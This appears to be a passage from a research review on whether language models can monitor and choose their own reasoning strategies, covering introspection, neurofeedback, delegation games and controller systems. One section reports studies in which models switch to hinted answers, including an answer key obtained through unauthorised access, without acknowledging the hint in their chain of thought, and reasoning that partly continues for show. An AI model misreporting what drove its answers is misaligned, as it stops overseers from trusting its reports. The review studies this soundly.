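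Models can partly describe preferences that they learned in training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for each option's attributes. In a separate conversation, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Untrained models' guesses scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models could not have worked out the weights from common sense. However, they may have learned the weights as a fact about themselves during training and recalled it later, without monitoring how they made any particular choice.

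### What the chain of thought leaves out

Claude explained its addition after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be part of the method as well as a description of it. Researchers test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It judged that the chain of thought did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases.

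| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged in the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Trusting a professor is a strategy that depends on certain conditions, such as the professor knowing the subject. A model that follows the professor but writes a chain of thought about chemistry misreports its strategy. If its answer is wrong, a reader who checks the chemistry will miss the reason.

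Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. A second grading method, which began by searching for keywords, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. An earlier Anthropic study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but his hints were more explicit and his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, so the increase does not show that models now disclose their reasons more often.

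All of Young's hints were wrong, and models may acknowledge correct ones less often. He cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint in their final answers. But the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

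A chain of thought can also continue after the model has settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before another model could identify it from the written reasoning. Stopping the reasoning early on these questions cut the number of tokens by up to 80% at similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, where the models seemed to be working the answer out, the reduction was at most 30%.

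Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's belief. So a remark such as "wait" often accompanies a real change of mind, even if some of the surrounding text is for show.

These results fit earlier research, from which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) concludes that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models. A chain of thought is probably a better guide to the model's method on a hard proof than on a question such as 36 + 59, which a model can answer without writing out any steps.

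### Can a model read its own internal signals?

A model that cannot describe its method might still detect that something is wrong, but only if it has access to some internal sign of trouble. Ji-An and colleagues tested models' access to their internal activity by adapting neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it.

The researchers gave a model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, recorded its activations (the numbers that its internal units produce) and calculated a score for each sentence:

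score = **h** · **v**

Here **h** is the list of activations, averaged over the sentence, and **v** is a direction that the researchers chose. The score measures how far the activations point in that direction. The researchers labelled a sentence 1 if its score was high and 0 if it was low. They then showed the model a series of labelled examples and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence.

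Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as moral versus immoral, and worse when the direction accounted for little of the variation in its activations. It was much less accurate than a perfect reading of the activations would allow. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them. If so, Claude may be unable to report on the units behind its "sum near 92".

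In another task, models had to shift their activity towards a given label. The shift was much larger when the models wrote the sentence themselves than when the researchers supplied it.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the visible text reveals the answer. If the sentences about kindness have the label 1, any reader can write another kind sentence without access to the model's activations. The same objection applies to predicting labels. Aoki and colleagues therefore had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn, so that the models could raise the score only by changing their internal activity. In a test with sentences about emotions and opinions, the activity drifted in the same direction whether the feedback rewarded that direction, rewarded the opposite or was random. Across the whole study, some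 effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

A follow-up study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026), separated models' skill at the task from their access to their own activations. When Gemma-4-31B could write freely, it moved scores based on its own activations by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But it moved scores based on other models' activations by similar amounts, so it had probably learned from the feedback what to write. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, scores differed by up to 2 points depending on whether the model was told to raise or lower them. So a few models can slightly influence their own activations without changing their words.

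Studies of models' reports about their own internal activity have produced similarly mixed results. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the activity of eight models. None of the models' reports distinguished a real alteration from a sham one, although a probe could detect the difference in the two models that the researchers examined directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence that altering a model's internal state causes a corresponding change in its reports. Neither result shows that a model can recognise an unsuitable strategy, because both studies tested alterations made by experimenters rather than the model's own mistakes.

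### Testing behaviour instead of reports

Researchers cannot ask animals for self-reports, so they let the animals opt out of trials when they are uncertain. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea. In its Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has answered earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The team scores a point for each right answer.

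Suppose that a model knows half of the answers and that its teammate gets half of any set of questions right. Always answering and always delegating both score 50%. A model that answered only the questions it knew would score

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The actual gains were much smaller. Ackerman tested models from 2024 and 2025, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than either member alone. That team gained 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

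Ackerman also measured whether models delegated the questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. After he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as question length, the relationship reached at most 0.3 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. When he instead measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, the relationship with delegation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models tended to do better.

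When deciding whether to delegate a question, the models were often influenced by its visible features at least as much as by their own uncertainty, and these features sometimes misled them. Several models delegated questions that required a number more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. They were delegating whatever looked hard, which fails when a question looks hard to people but is easy for the model.

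Deciding whether to delegate is a choice between strategies, so the game tests control as well as monitoring. Some models tended not to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's weak performance. If so, the model could have detected its uncertainty without using it to decide when to delegate.

His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model learns that its previous answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating the answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to choose again, but at most half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in ways that no simpler strategy could explain on both sets of questions.

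### Is the gap between monitoring and control established?

In earlier experiments, some models detected a problem but carried on anyway. For example, DeepSeek R1's responses expressed doubt about nearly every incomplete maths question, but it still answered most of them. Researchers need to measure monitoring and control in the same models to find out whether this pattern is general.

*MIRROR* (2026) tests 16 models and concludes that control is the bottleneck. The models had some knowledge of their own abilities, though all were overconfident. The researchers then took control away from the models in stages. In a repeat with five models, this reduced failures by an average of 70%.

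That result only partly supports the conclusion. An outside rule that stops a model from acting can prevent failures even if the model's monitoring is poor, but a rule that stopped it too often would also prevent successes. In a preregistered analysis, the mismatch between the models' self-knowledge and their performance predicted their failures no better than raw accuracy did. The models may have failed to use what they knew, or the measure may have captured little that was useful for the decision.

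*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in open models with 7 billion to 15 billion parameters. The confidence these models stated partway through a solution did not fall after an error. But when the researchers inserted an expression of uncertainty at the faulty step, the models changed their behaviour and could sometimes repair the mistake. The reason they did not flag errors themselves is unclear. A model may tend to approve what it has just written, may be unable to spot the error, or may represent it internally without stating it.

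The gap is well documented in particular cases, but no single weakness explains all of them. *MIRROR* and the uncertainty study used different models, tasks and measures, any of which may explain why their results disagree. Monitoring and control scores also have no common unit, so it is hard to say that a model is worse at one than at the other.

Recent benchmarks focus on whether models can judge if their answers are right. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) builds on Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control, but it tests whether a model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework of the abilities that tests of general intelligence should cover, includes correcting errors and choosing learning strategies under metacognitive control. Its example of choosing a learning strategy is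 a learner who stops studying what they already know well. This is a choice of strategy, but a much narrower one than deciding whether to calculate, recall a solution or ask for a missing fact.

A test of whether models know which strategy they are using would have to compare their descriptions with their behaviour, as the experiment with random weights did. Luchins's water jar problems could be used to test this for a whole procedure. If a model gave the wrong answer that the practised recipe produces, that would show that it had used the recipe, whatever it reported.

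## Why does the failure occur, and is metacognition the right diagnosis?

When a model picks the wrong strategy, the cause may be its training or its architecture (how the network is built). Johnson and colleagues consider both. But a model can also give a wrong answer for reasons other than its choice of strategy. It may have lacked a fact, lost its notes, misread the question, or had the right method but been unable to carry it out.

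### What training rewards

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its outputs fall short of the desired ones. Johnson and colleagues point out that the loss usually depends on the outputs, not the reasoning behind them, so an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model that recommends driving to the car wash gets the same loss whether it answers out of habit or has worked out why the car must be there.

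Training on outputs can still improve the choice of method, because a badly chosen method tends to produce wrong answers. Johnson and colleagues accept that such training may indirectly select for sound strategies. This selection is weaker when a familiar method works on nearly all the training problems, because a model then loses little by never checking whether the method fits. In the invented example with strategies A and B, the benefit of detecting poor fit was twelve times as large when 60% of problems were altered as when 5% were.

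If this explanation is right, models should be worst at the choices that their training seldom tested. Some results fit this prediction. Two reasoning models declined unanswerable questions less often than the models they came from, as we would expect if the extra training mostly rewarded answers to solvable problems. Models also check their work less on ill-structured problems, which have no answer to verify. But companies rarely publish their training problems, so outsiders cannot count how many penalize a misapplied method.

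### The argument from architecture

Johnson and colleagues also raise the possibility that no amount of training would give current models human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language would teach a squirrel to talk. In a language model, information passes up through a stack of layers once for each token, and later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones during that pass. If a late layer held a signal that the current method was failing, the signal could reach the early layers only through the text, because the model reads each token it writes before producing the next. Johnson and colleagues add that models predict one token ahead without explicit planning, whereas metacognition requires reflecting on one's thoughts and devising ways to regulate them.

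However, a chain of thought supplies some of the missing feedback. Once a model has written that a method is not working, that remark passes through every layer as the model produces later tokens. This may help explain why several models that got the car wash question wrong got it right when they reasoned first. Johnson and colleagues also concede that models can plan to some degree, for example when they write rhyming poetry. When a model plans a rhyme, a word it has not yet written influences the words before it.

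Models have also improved without changes to their architecture. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. Accuracy rose from 31% to 54%, although the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two harness settings.

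An architecture with more feedback may still be more efficient. Chollet and colleagues also describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly feeds its answer and internal state back into itself. It has only 7 million parameters but solved 8% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 45% of those in its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. It is a specialised puzzle solver, so its scores do not show that feedback improves the choice between strategies. The gains from better harnesses show that architecture alone did not cause the earlier failures, but current models could still have a limit that no experiment has reached.

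### Does the model lack the knowledge?

A model that fails because it lacks a fact should also fail when asked about that fact directly. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark of brainteasers, found average accuracy of 40% on questions with an unstated physical condition. It attributes the errors to a failure to activate knowledge, because models "know" that a car has to be at the car wash. Low accuracy alone cannot establish this, since models that lacked the knowledge would also score low.

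Wu and colleagues did ask models directly about the flawed premise, and the models usually rejected it. But the researchers asked only in cases where the model had already pointed out the flaw and then complied anyway, so its first answer had shown that it knew. For DeepSeek-R1, these cases made up 16.1% of all requests. In about 60% of requests, the model raised the problem too late or not at all. The follow-up test did not cover those requests, so missing knowledge could explain some of those failures, though a model very likely knows that sand falls through a funnel.

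Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on how well their training data cover a subject, and that human reasoning is not limited in the same way. In their view, AI can reliably automate a type of task if the training data cover it well enough and the task provides feedback that a system can verify. If they are right, a model that failed in an unfamiliar environment had no suitable strategy to choose from, so better judgement of strategy fit would not have helped.

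Chollet and colleagues' evidence includes an example from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC Prize Foundation gave the model ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or mentioning colours, yet its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, but Chollet and colleagues admit that they cannot tell how much this raised its score. Recognising a puzzle's format also doesn't mean that the model can solve it.

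Their report describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, so some of these puzzles can be solved without broad training. However, its designers built it for grid puzzles, so its design may include some prior knowledge.

Chollet and colleagues published the claim in January 2026, and later results rule out its strongest form. GPT-6 Astra scored well on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, and far better when only the harness changed. The model had the same knowledge both times, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of what it missed the first time.

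A looser version of the claim is still tenable. Chollet and colleagues allowed that models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know if they know the broader field, and newer models may have trained on similar games. The games also meet the feedback condition, because they show when a level is complete. But if every success is taken as evidence of good coverage, no result could refute the claim. To test it, researchers would have to measure coverage before seeing the scores.

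### Lost records, odd wording and cautious habits

If a model fails because it has lost its earlier reasoning or observations, restoring them should help, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But lost information cannot explain failure on a single question, such as the one about the car wash, which has no earlier record to lose. A complete record can also do harm. Several search agents changed course less often when they could see ten fruitless searches, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview escaped a repeated strategy more easily when a memory system had compressed the conversation.

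A model may also mistake a puzzle's altered wording for a typing error. If so, telling it that the wording is deliberate should remove the failure. One puzzle in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* involves a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and calculated the growth in Fibonacci's original puzzle. A model without extended reasoning took the words literally and got the answer right. Where an alteration left several plausible answers, the paper added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". These instructions indicate which answer to prefer, but not that a strange phrase is intended.

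A model can detect an anomaly in its own answer but wrongly attribute it to the user. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaces every "the" in a model's answer with another word while the model is writing. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B was asked how many letters are in the English alphabet. After "doormat" appeared in its answer, it suggested that the user had mistyped "English alphabet". This is one example from a fairly small, older model, so it shows only that the error can happen.

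Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the failures on the CORE-100 pairs, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which human raters largely agreed.

A model that is cautious by habit should be right when a condition applies and wrong when it does not. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern but Llama 4 Scout does not. Llama stuck with the cautious action in 39 scenarios and with the tempting one in 19. Caution also cannot explain the original car wash error, since a cautious model would have recommended taking the car.

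### Can the model carry out the better method?

A model may fail because the right method is too hard for it. Such a model should still fail when someone tells it which method to use.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied advice of this kind. They collected 4,895 difficult mathematics problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model, and extracted strategies such as using symmetry or setting up coordinates. They then gave the strategies, one at a time, to two reasoning models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. For a strategy *s*, a problem *x* and a model *m*, with the prompt and settings held fixed, they define the strategy's usefulness as

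*U*(*s* | *x*; *m*) = *P*(*m* solves *x* when given *s*)

The strategies that appeared most often in successful solutions were not always the most useful as advice. Advice to split a problem into cases tended to work better when it came from a model's solution, while advice to use prime factorisation tended to work better when it came from a person's. Liang and colleagues suggest that people's solutions are often brief and rely on implicit steps that a model may not be able to fill in.

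Strategy fit is harder to define because *U* depends on the model as well as the problem. A model that works through laborious algebra because it could not finish an elegant proof may have chosen well, even though a grader who compared its choice with an expert's would record a mistake.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models learn to recite procedures separately from learning to execute them. In the internal representations it examined, instructions for a calculation formed one cluster, far from calculations such as 56 × 76 = 4256. But instructions and equations also look very different as text, so the distance between their representations does not show that a model cannot use one to guide the other.

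*MATH-Perturb* offers some evidence that failing to notice a change does not explain all of the errors models make on altered problems. For all but three of the models it tested, fewer than 10% of these errors repeated the answer to the original problem. The rest could include slips in carrying out the right method. They could also include uses of the old method, which gives a new wrong answer when applied to new numbers, like the 42 units in Luchins's water jar puzzle.

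In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested choosing a strategy separately from executing it. The test used a game in which Row wins more by matching Column's choice and Column wins more by avoiding a match.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

A predictable player can lose out, so each should choose at random in the right proportions. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns *p* + 2(1 − *p*) from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from Right. These are equal when *p* = 1/2. At any other value, Column does better with one option, which Row would rather Column not choose. Row should therefore play Top half the time however large *k* is, while Column should adjust to *k* by playing Left with probability 1/*k*.

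When *k* was 8 and the models reasoned before answering, all six that Foster tested chose Top in at least 95% of their replies. People had made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, where 96% chose Top. An opponent who expected this would always play Right and collect the larger prize.

The models might have known the right proportions but been unable to produce them. Foster tested this with a separate task that told them to choose one letter with a given probability. None did so reliably without help, but they came close with a tool that supplied random numbers. Most models remained exploitable in the game even with the tool, so poor execution was not the only problem.

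The models' choice was less clearly a mistake in the game as described. The instructions described a single round against a stranger and did not include a goal of maximising earnings. If Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*, Row earns the same on average from Top as from Bottom. Always playing Top lowers Row's earnings only against someone who expects it, which is more likely if many people use the same model and opponents learn its habits.

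### What would show that a model adapts?

Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that correct answers, plausible reasoning and efficient play are all weak evidence of adaptation. Foster's results show how answers can mislead. In all 1,440 of its replies as Row when *k* was 2, Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the instructions. Because Foster had put each action first half the time, Gemma 4 played Top in exactly half of those replies, which looked like a perfect random mix.

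A chain of thought shows what a model wrote on one occasion, but not what it would have written given different evidence. Efficiency is also ambiguous. Astra's low action counts in the ARC-AGI-3 games show that it wasted few moves on wrong theories, but it could have done so by guessing well at the start or by revising quickly.

Repeated attempts create another difficulty. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and learns nothing from its failures. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts is

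1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A system's eventual success could look like learning, so Kim and Kim recommend fixing, or at least reporting, how many attempts and how much computation it may use.

The main proposal is to change something that should affect the system's behaviour and check whether the right part of that behaviour changes. Researchers should also change things that should have no effect, because a system that reacts to everything is unstable rather than adaptive. To test a system partway through a task, they can start several copies from the same history and give each one different evidence.

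Kim and Kim illustrate this with an ARC-AGI-3 game in which an object hangs between two endpoints. Suppose a player believes the white endpoint can move and the grey one is fixed.

| What the player sees next | What an adaptive player should do |
|---|---|
| Clicking the grey endpoint swaps the roles of the two | Give up the belief that the grey endpoint is fixed |
| Clicking an empty cell moves the white endpoint there | Keep the belief that the white endpoint can move |
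| Clicking an obstacle moves nothing | Keep both beliefs |
| Nothing new | Continue as before |

Some experiments already work this way, including CORE-100 and Xiao and Yu's test of search agents. Kim and Kim give worked examples but no test results of their own. They also stress that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

### A decisive test

To isolate the choice of strategy, an experiment would need one model, proof that the model can carry out both methods, and pairs of problems that differ only in which method fits. In the baker's problem, for example, a loaf takes 40 minutes to bake, and the model has to say how long six loaves will take. The answer is 40 minutes if the oven holds six loaves and 6 × 40 = 240 minutes if it holds only one.

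The researchers would ask both questions without advice, then ask them again and say which method to use. Four hypothetical models might score as follows.

| Accuracy without advice → with advice (invented figures) | Oven holds six | Oven holds one |
|---|---|---|
| Judges fit well | 95% → 95% | 95% → 95% |
| Always multiplies | 5% → 95% | 95% → 95% |
| Can multiply but never does | 95% → 95% | 5% → 95% |
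| Cannot multiply | 95% → 95% | 5% → 5% |

Without advice, a model that never multiplies has the same scores as one that cannot. With advice, only the model that can multiply recovers.

If a model solves the baker's problem only after being told not to multiply, it may have misjudged whether multiplication fit the problem, or it may not have known that loaves can bake side by side. Researchers would have to test for that knowledge separately. They would also need to try a neutral instruction of the same length, in case any extra instruction makes the model more careful. Leading models would find the baker's problem easy, so a real test would need problems whose methods are simple to carry out but hard to choose between.

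*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes whether a model can follow a prescribed strategy from whether it can find the best one itself. Foster's experiment comes closer to the full design because it varied the game and checked execution separately. But it did not tell the models which proportions to use in the game itself, so it could not measure how far they would have recovered with that instruction.

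### Is "metacognition" just another name for poor generalisation?

Models often do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on others. A critic could say that calling this a failure of metacognition renames the pattern without explaining it.

The two diagnoses predict different results when a model is told which method to use. If the model generalises poorly in every respect, it should also have trouble carrying out the right method on an unfamiliar problem, so the advice should not help much. If it only chooses badly, the advice should restore most of its lost accuracy, and should help only on the problems where it had chosen wrongly.

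The evidence for such a pattern is mixed. Li and colleagues found that stating the hidden condition on CORE-100 helped most in the three models that missed conditions most often, and raised accuracy by no more than 7 percentage points in each of the others. This roughly fits the pattern, although they told the models about the condition and not which action to take. Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually solved the car wash problem when made to describe the task, without being given any new facts. But a similar success with Sonnet 4.6 largely disappeared when Jo placed the instructions inside a long prompt. Liang and colleagues found that even correct and relevant strategies often fail to help, which is what we would expect if execution were the problem.

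The critic would be partly right even if the model recovered fully, because a model learns to choose strategies from its training problems, and choosing badly on new ones is itself a failure to generalise. In Lieder and Griffiths's terms, the rule that assigns strategies to problems has failed to carry over, while the strategies still work. The metacognitive diagnosis identifies which part of the process generalised badly. It does not establish that the model has a separate system for monitoring its own thinking, because a learned association between problem types and methods could produce the same pattern of recovery.

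## Can strategy selection be trained or engineered?

If a model can carry out the right strategy but tends to pick the wrong one, developers can try to improve how it chooses. Jo did this for the car wash question by changing the prompt, but that leaves the work to whoever writes the prompt. Other researchers have used a separate controller to choose the strategy, trained a model to choose it, or had an agent turn its theory of a problem into a program and test it.

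Any of these systems could score higher without choosing strategies better, either because it used more computation or because its designers built in knowledge of the test. Gains would be most convincing if they held with the same amount of computation and on kinds of problems the designers had not prepared for.

### A controller that assigns the work

Suppose an agent has a promising proof that relies on an unproved lemma (a smaller result). It can try to prove the lemma, check the rest of the argument or start again with a different approach. Many agents make such decisions in passing, in the same stream of text as the work itself. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave these decisions to a controller, which does none of the mathematics and assigns tasks to other copies of the model, called workers. The controller repeats four stages:

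1. Assess: it reads the workers' new results, judges whether each is correct, and updates a short summary of progress.
2. Propose: it lists possible next steps. It does not see the remaining budget at this stage, so a valuable but expensive step can still make the list.
3. Evaluate: it weighs the steps against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. Dispatch: it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results each worker will see, or it stops and submits a result that already exists.

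The last stage can protect a worker from earlier mistakes by withholding earlier results. Some search agents changed course less often after reading a record of dead ends.

Dahal and colleagues compared this system with a simpler agent that had the same workers and the same limit on model calls, but chose each action in a single step after reading the full history. They tested both on 30 olympiad-style proofs, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, long reasoning problems from five fields, and a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour.

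| Score (%), simple agent → controller | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long reasoning problems | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller system scored higher than the simple agent in all 12 comparisons, although some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. On the program task, each system could make up to 1,200 calls. With GPT-5.5, the simple agent stopped after about 18% of them, while the controller system used nearly all of them, so its 7.8-point gain came with about five times as many calls.

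Opus 4.8 provides a closer comparison, because its simple agent did keep working when it had a larger allowance. It doubled its calls from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%, so more work alone brought little improvement. However, the controller's deliberation also counts towards the allowance. When each system had only 400 calls, the controller scored 56.6% with Opus 4.8, about six points below the simple agent. Dahal and colleagues counted calls, not tokens, so they draw no conclusions about performance at equal cost.

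One result suggests that the controller improved monitoring. Dahal and colleagues asked each worker how confident it was in its answer and compared this with the controller's verdict. For Gemini's proofs, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, which is close to chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The gap was smaller for the other two models, and there was almost none for GPT-5.5 on the long reasoning problems.

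Better monitoring did not always improve the final answer. The controller did worse than the simple agent on the long reasoning problems about chess, though it did better in the other four fields. A preliminary look at the records suggests that it kept reconsidering correct answers until it changed them. Zhang's formula for revision describes the same danger, since every extra review gives a system another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

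The experiment also cannot show which part of the design helped. The controller had separate stages, a short summary and access to stored results, while the simple agent had no stages and had to reread a history that sometimes exceeded a million characters. Some of the gain may have come from the shorter text rather than better decisions.

### Picking a method or naming what is missing

A controller can also work inside a single problem. In the system that Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoT²-Meta*, a model grows a tree of partial solutions. It can extend each branch in three ways: by continuing directly, breaking the problem into parts, or verifying what it has so far. The model then grades every new step from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

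step score = 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × logic + 0.3 × self-correction

The controller averages these scores along a branch and combines the average with the model's confidence in the whole solution, giving the average slightly more weight. It drops a branch that scores below 0.35 and submits one that reaches 0.90. If a promising branch contains a weak step, the controller keeps everything before that step and has the model rewrite the rest. If no branch is good enough, the controller can decline to answer.

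Under the grading rule, a flawless step would score at most 0.7, because credit for self-correction requires catching an earlier error. Even with full confidence, a branch of such steps would reach only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, which is too low to stop. Unless the model grades generously, the controller will keep working on a perfect solution. It used an average of 15.2 of its 16 permitted calls, which is consistent with rarely stopping early.

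With a Claude 4.5 model and at most 16 calls per problem, the system averaged 79.3% on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.3% for the best rival, a search method called ReST-MCTS. This advantage does not seem to come from extra computation, since the system used 5,280 tokens per problem on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while ReST-MCTS used 13,990. When Ma and colleagues stopped the controller from dropping weak branches, accuracy in mathematics fell by 4.6 points and token use nearly doubled.

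The absolute scores may be unreliable, because the paper lists the system's mathematics accuracy with 16 calls as 92.8% in one table and 77.1% in another. Its lead over ReST-MCTS is about three points in both tables. There is also little evidence about unfamiliar problems. Ma and colleagues describe five of the benchmarks as outside the usual distribution, but these include HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that has been public since 2021.

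Ma and colleagues sorted 115 of the system's failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The base model produced no valid solution, and every rival method also failed | 58.2% |
| The budget ran out before a convincing solution appeared | 18.3% |
| The grader preferred a wrong solution to a right one | 13.9% |
| The controller dropped a branch that would have worked | 9.6% |

The controller therefore misjudged or discarded a solution that was correct, or would have become correct, in only less than a quarter of failures. Ma and colleagues conclude that the base model is now the main limit. But the first category may combine two problems. In one example, the model found the right strategy but made the same arithmetic error on every branch, which is a failure of execution. In other cases, the model might have been able to carry out the right method but never thought of it. Telling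 the model which method to use would distinguish the two problems.

Three general-purpose methods are a short list to choose from. Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did away with the list. Their system asks what kind of thinking a problem still needs. It first rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as abstraction, spatial reasoning and picking out relevant information, and keeps the four highest. After each round of work, it estimates how much of each demand remains, notes missing facts and things to check, and writes an instruction for the next step in its own words. It also sets the level of effort:

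effort = 0.45 × largest demand + 0.25 × average demand + 0.75 × uncertainty + 0.75 × risk

Uncertainty and risk (signs of contradiction or going in circles) each run from 0 to 1. One unsolved difficulty is enough to keep the effort high. If uncertainty and risk are both 0, a problem with one remaining demand of 4 and three of 0 gets an effort of 2.05, while a problem with four remaining demands of 1 gets only 0.7, though the total demand is the same.

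In one programming problem, the system abandoned a strategy that did not fit. The task was to swap two pieces on a network of points and lines in as few moves as possible, without letting them collide. The system recognised a textbook situation and chose Suurballe's algorithm, which finds two routes that share no line. It wrote a full program, and its estimates of uncertainty and remaining demand fell almost to zero. It then tested the idea on unusual networks and found that the pieces could follow each other along the same line to a loop, swap places there and come back. The two routes could therefore share a line, so the algorithm's condition did not hold. The system's uncertainty rose to 0.8, and over the remaining rounds it worked out a different method that solved the problem.

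That is one chosen example, and the averages suggest that such reversals explain only part of the gain.

| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Meta-Reasoner, which picks from a list of strategies | 81.8% | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| Scoville and colleagues' loop without demand ratings | 83.9% | 78.7% | 70.9% |
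| Full system | 84.2% | 79.2% | 71.8% |

Rating the demands is the system's distinctive idea, but it added less than one point for each model. Most of the improvement over a chain of thought came from the rest of the loop. Gemini finished about 96% of its problems in one round, so later rounds can account for at most about four of the 14 points it gained.

Scoville and colleagues also report gains of up to 65 points over asking the model directly, but that baseline understates what the models can do. GPT-5.4 scored only 5% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems when asked directly, while the much older DeepSeek-R1 can solve more than 70% of the 2024 problems. Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that the extra calls make their system considerably more expensive, and suggest that the version without demand ratings may be better when tokens are limited.

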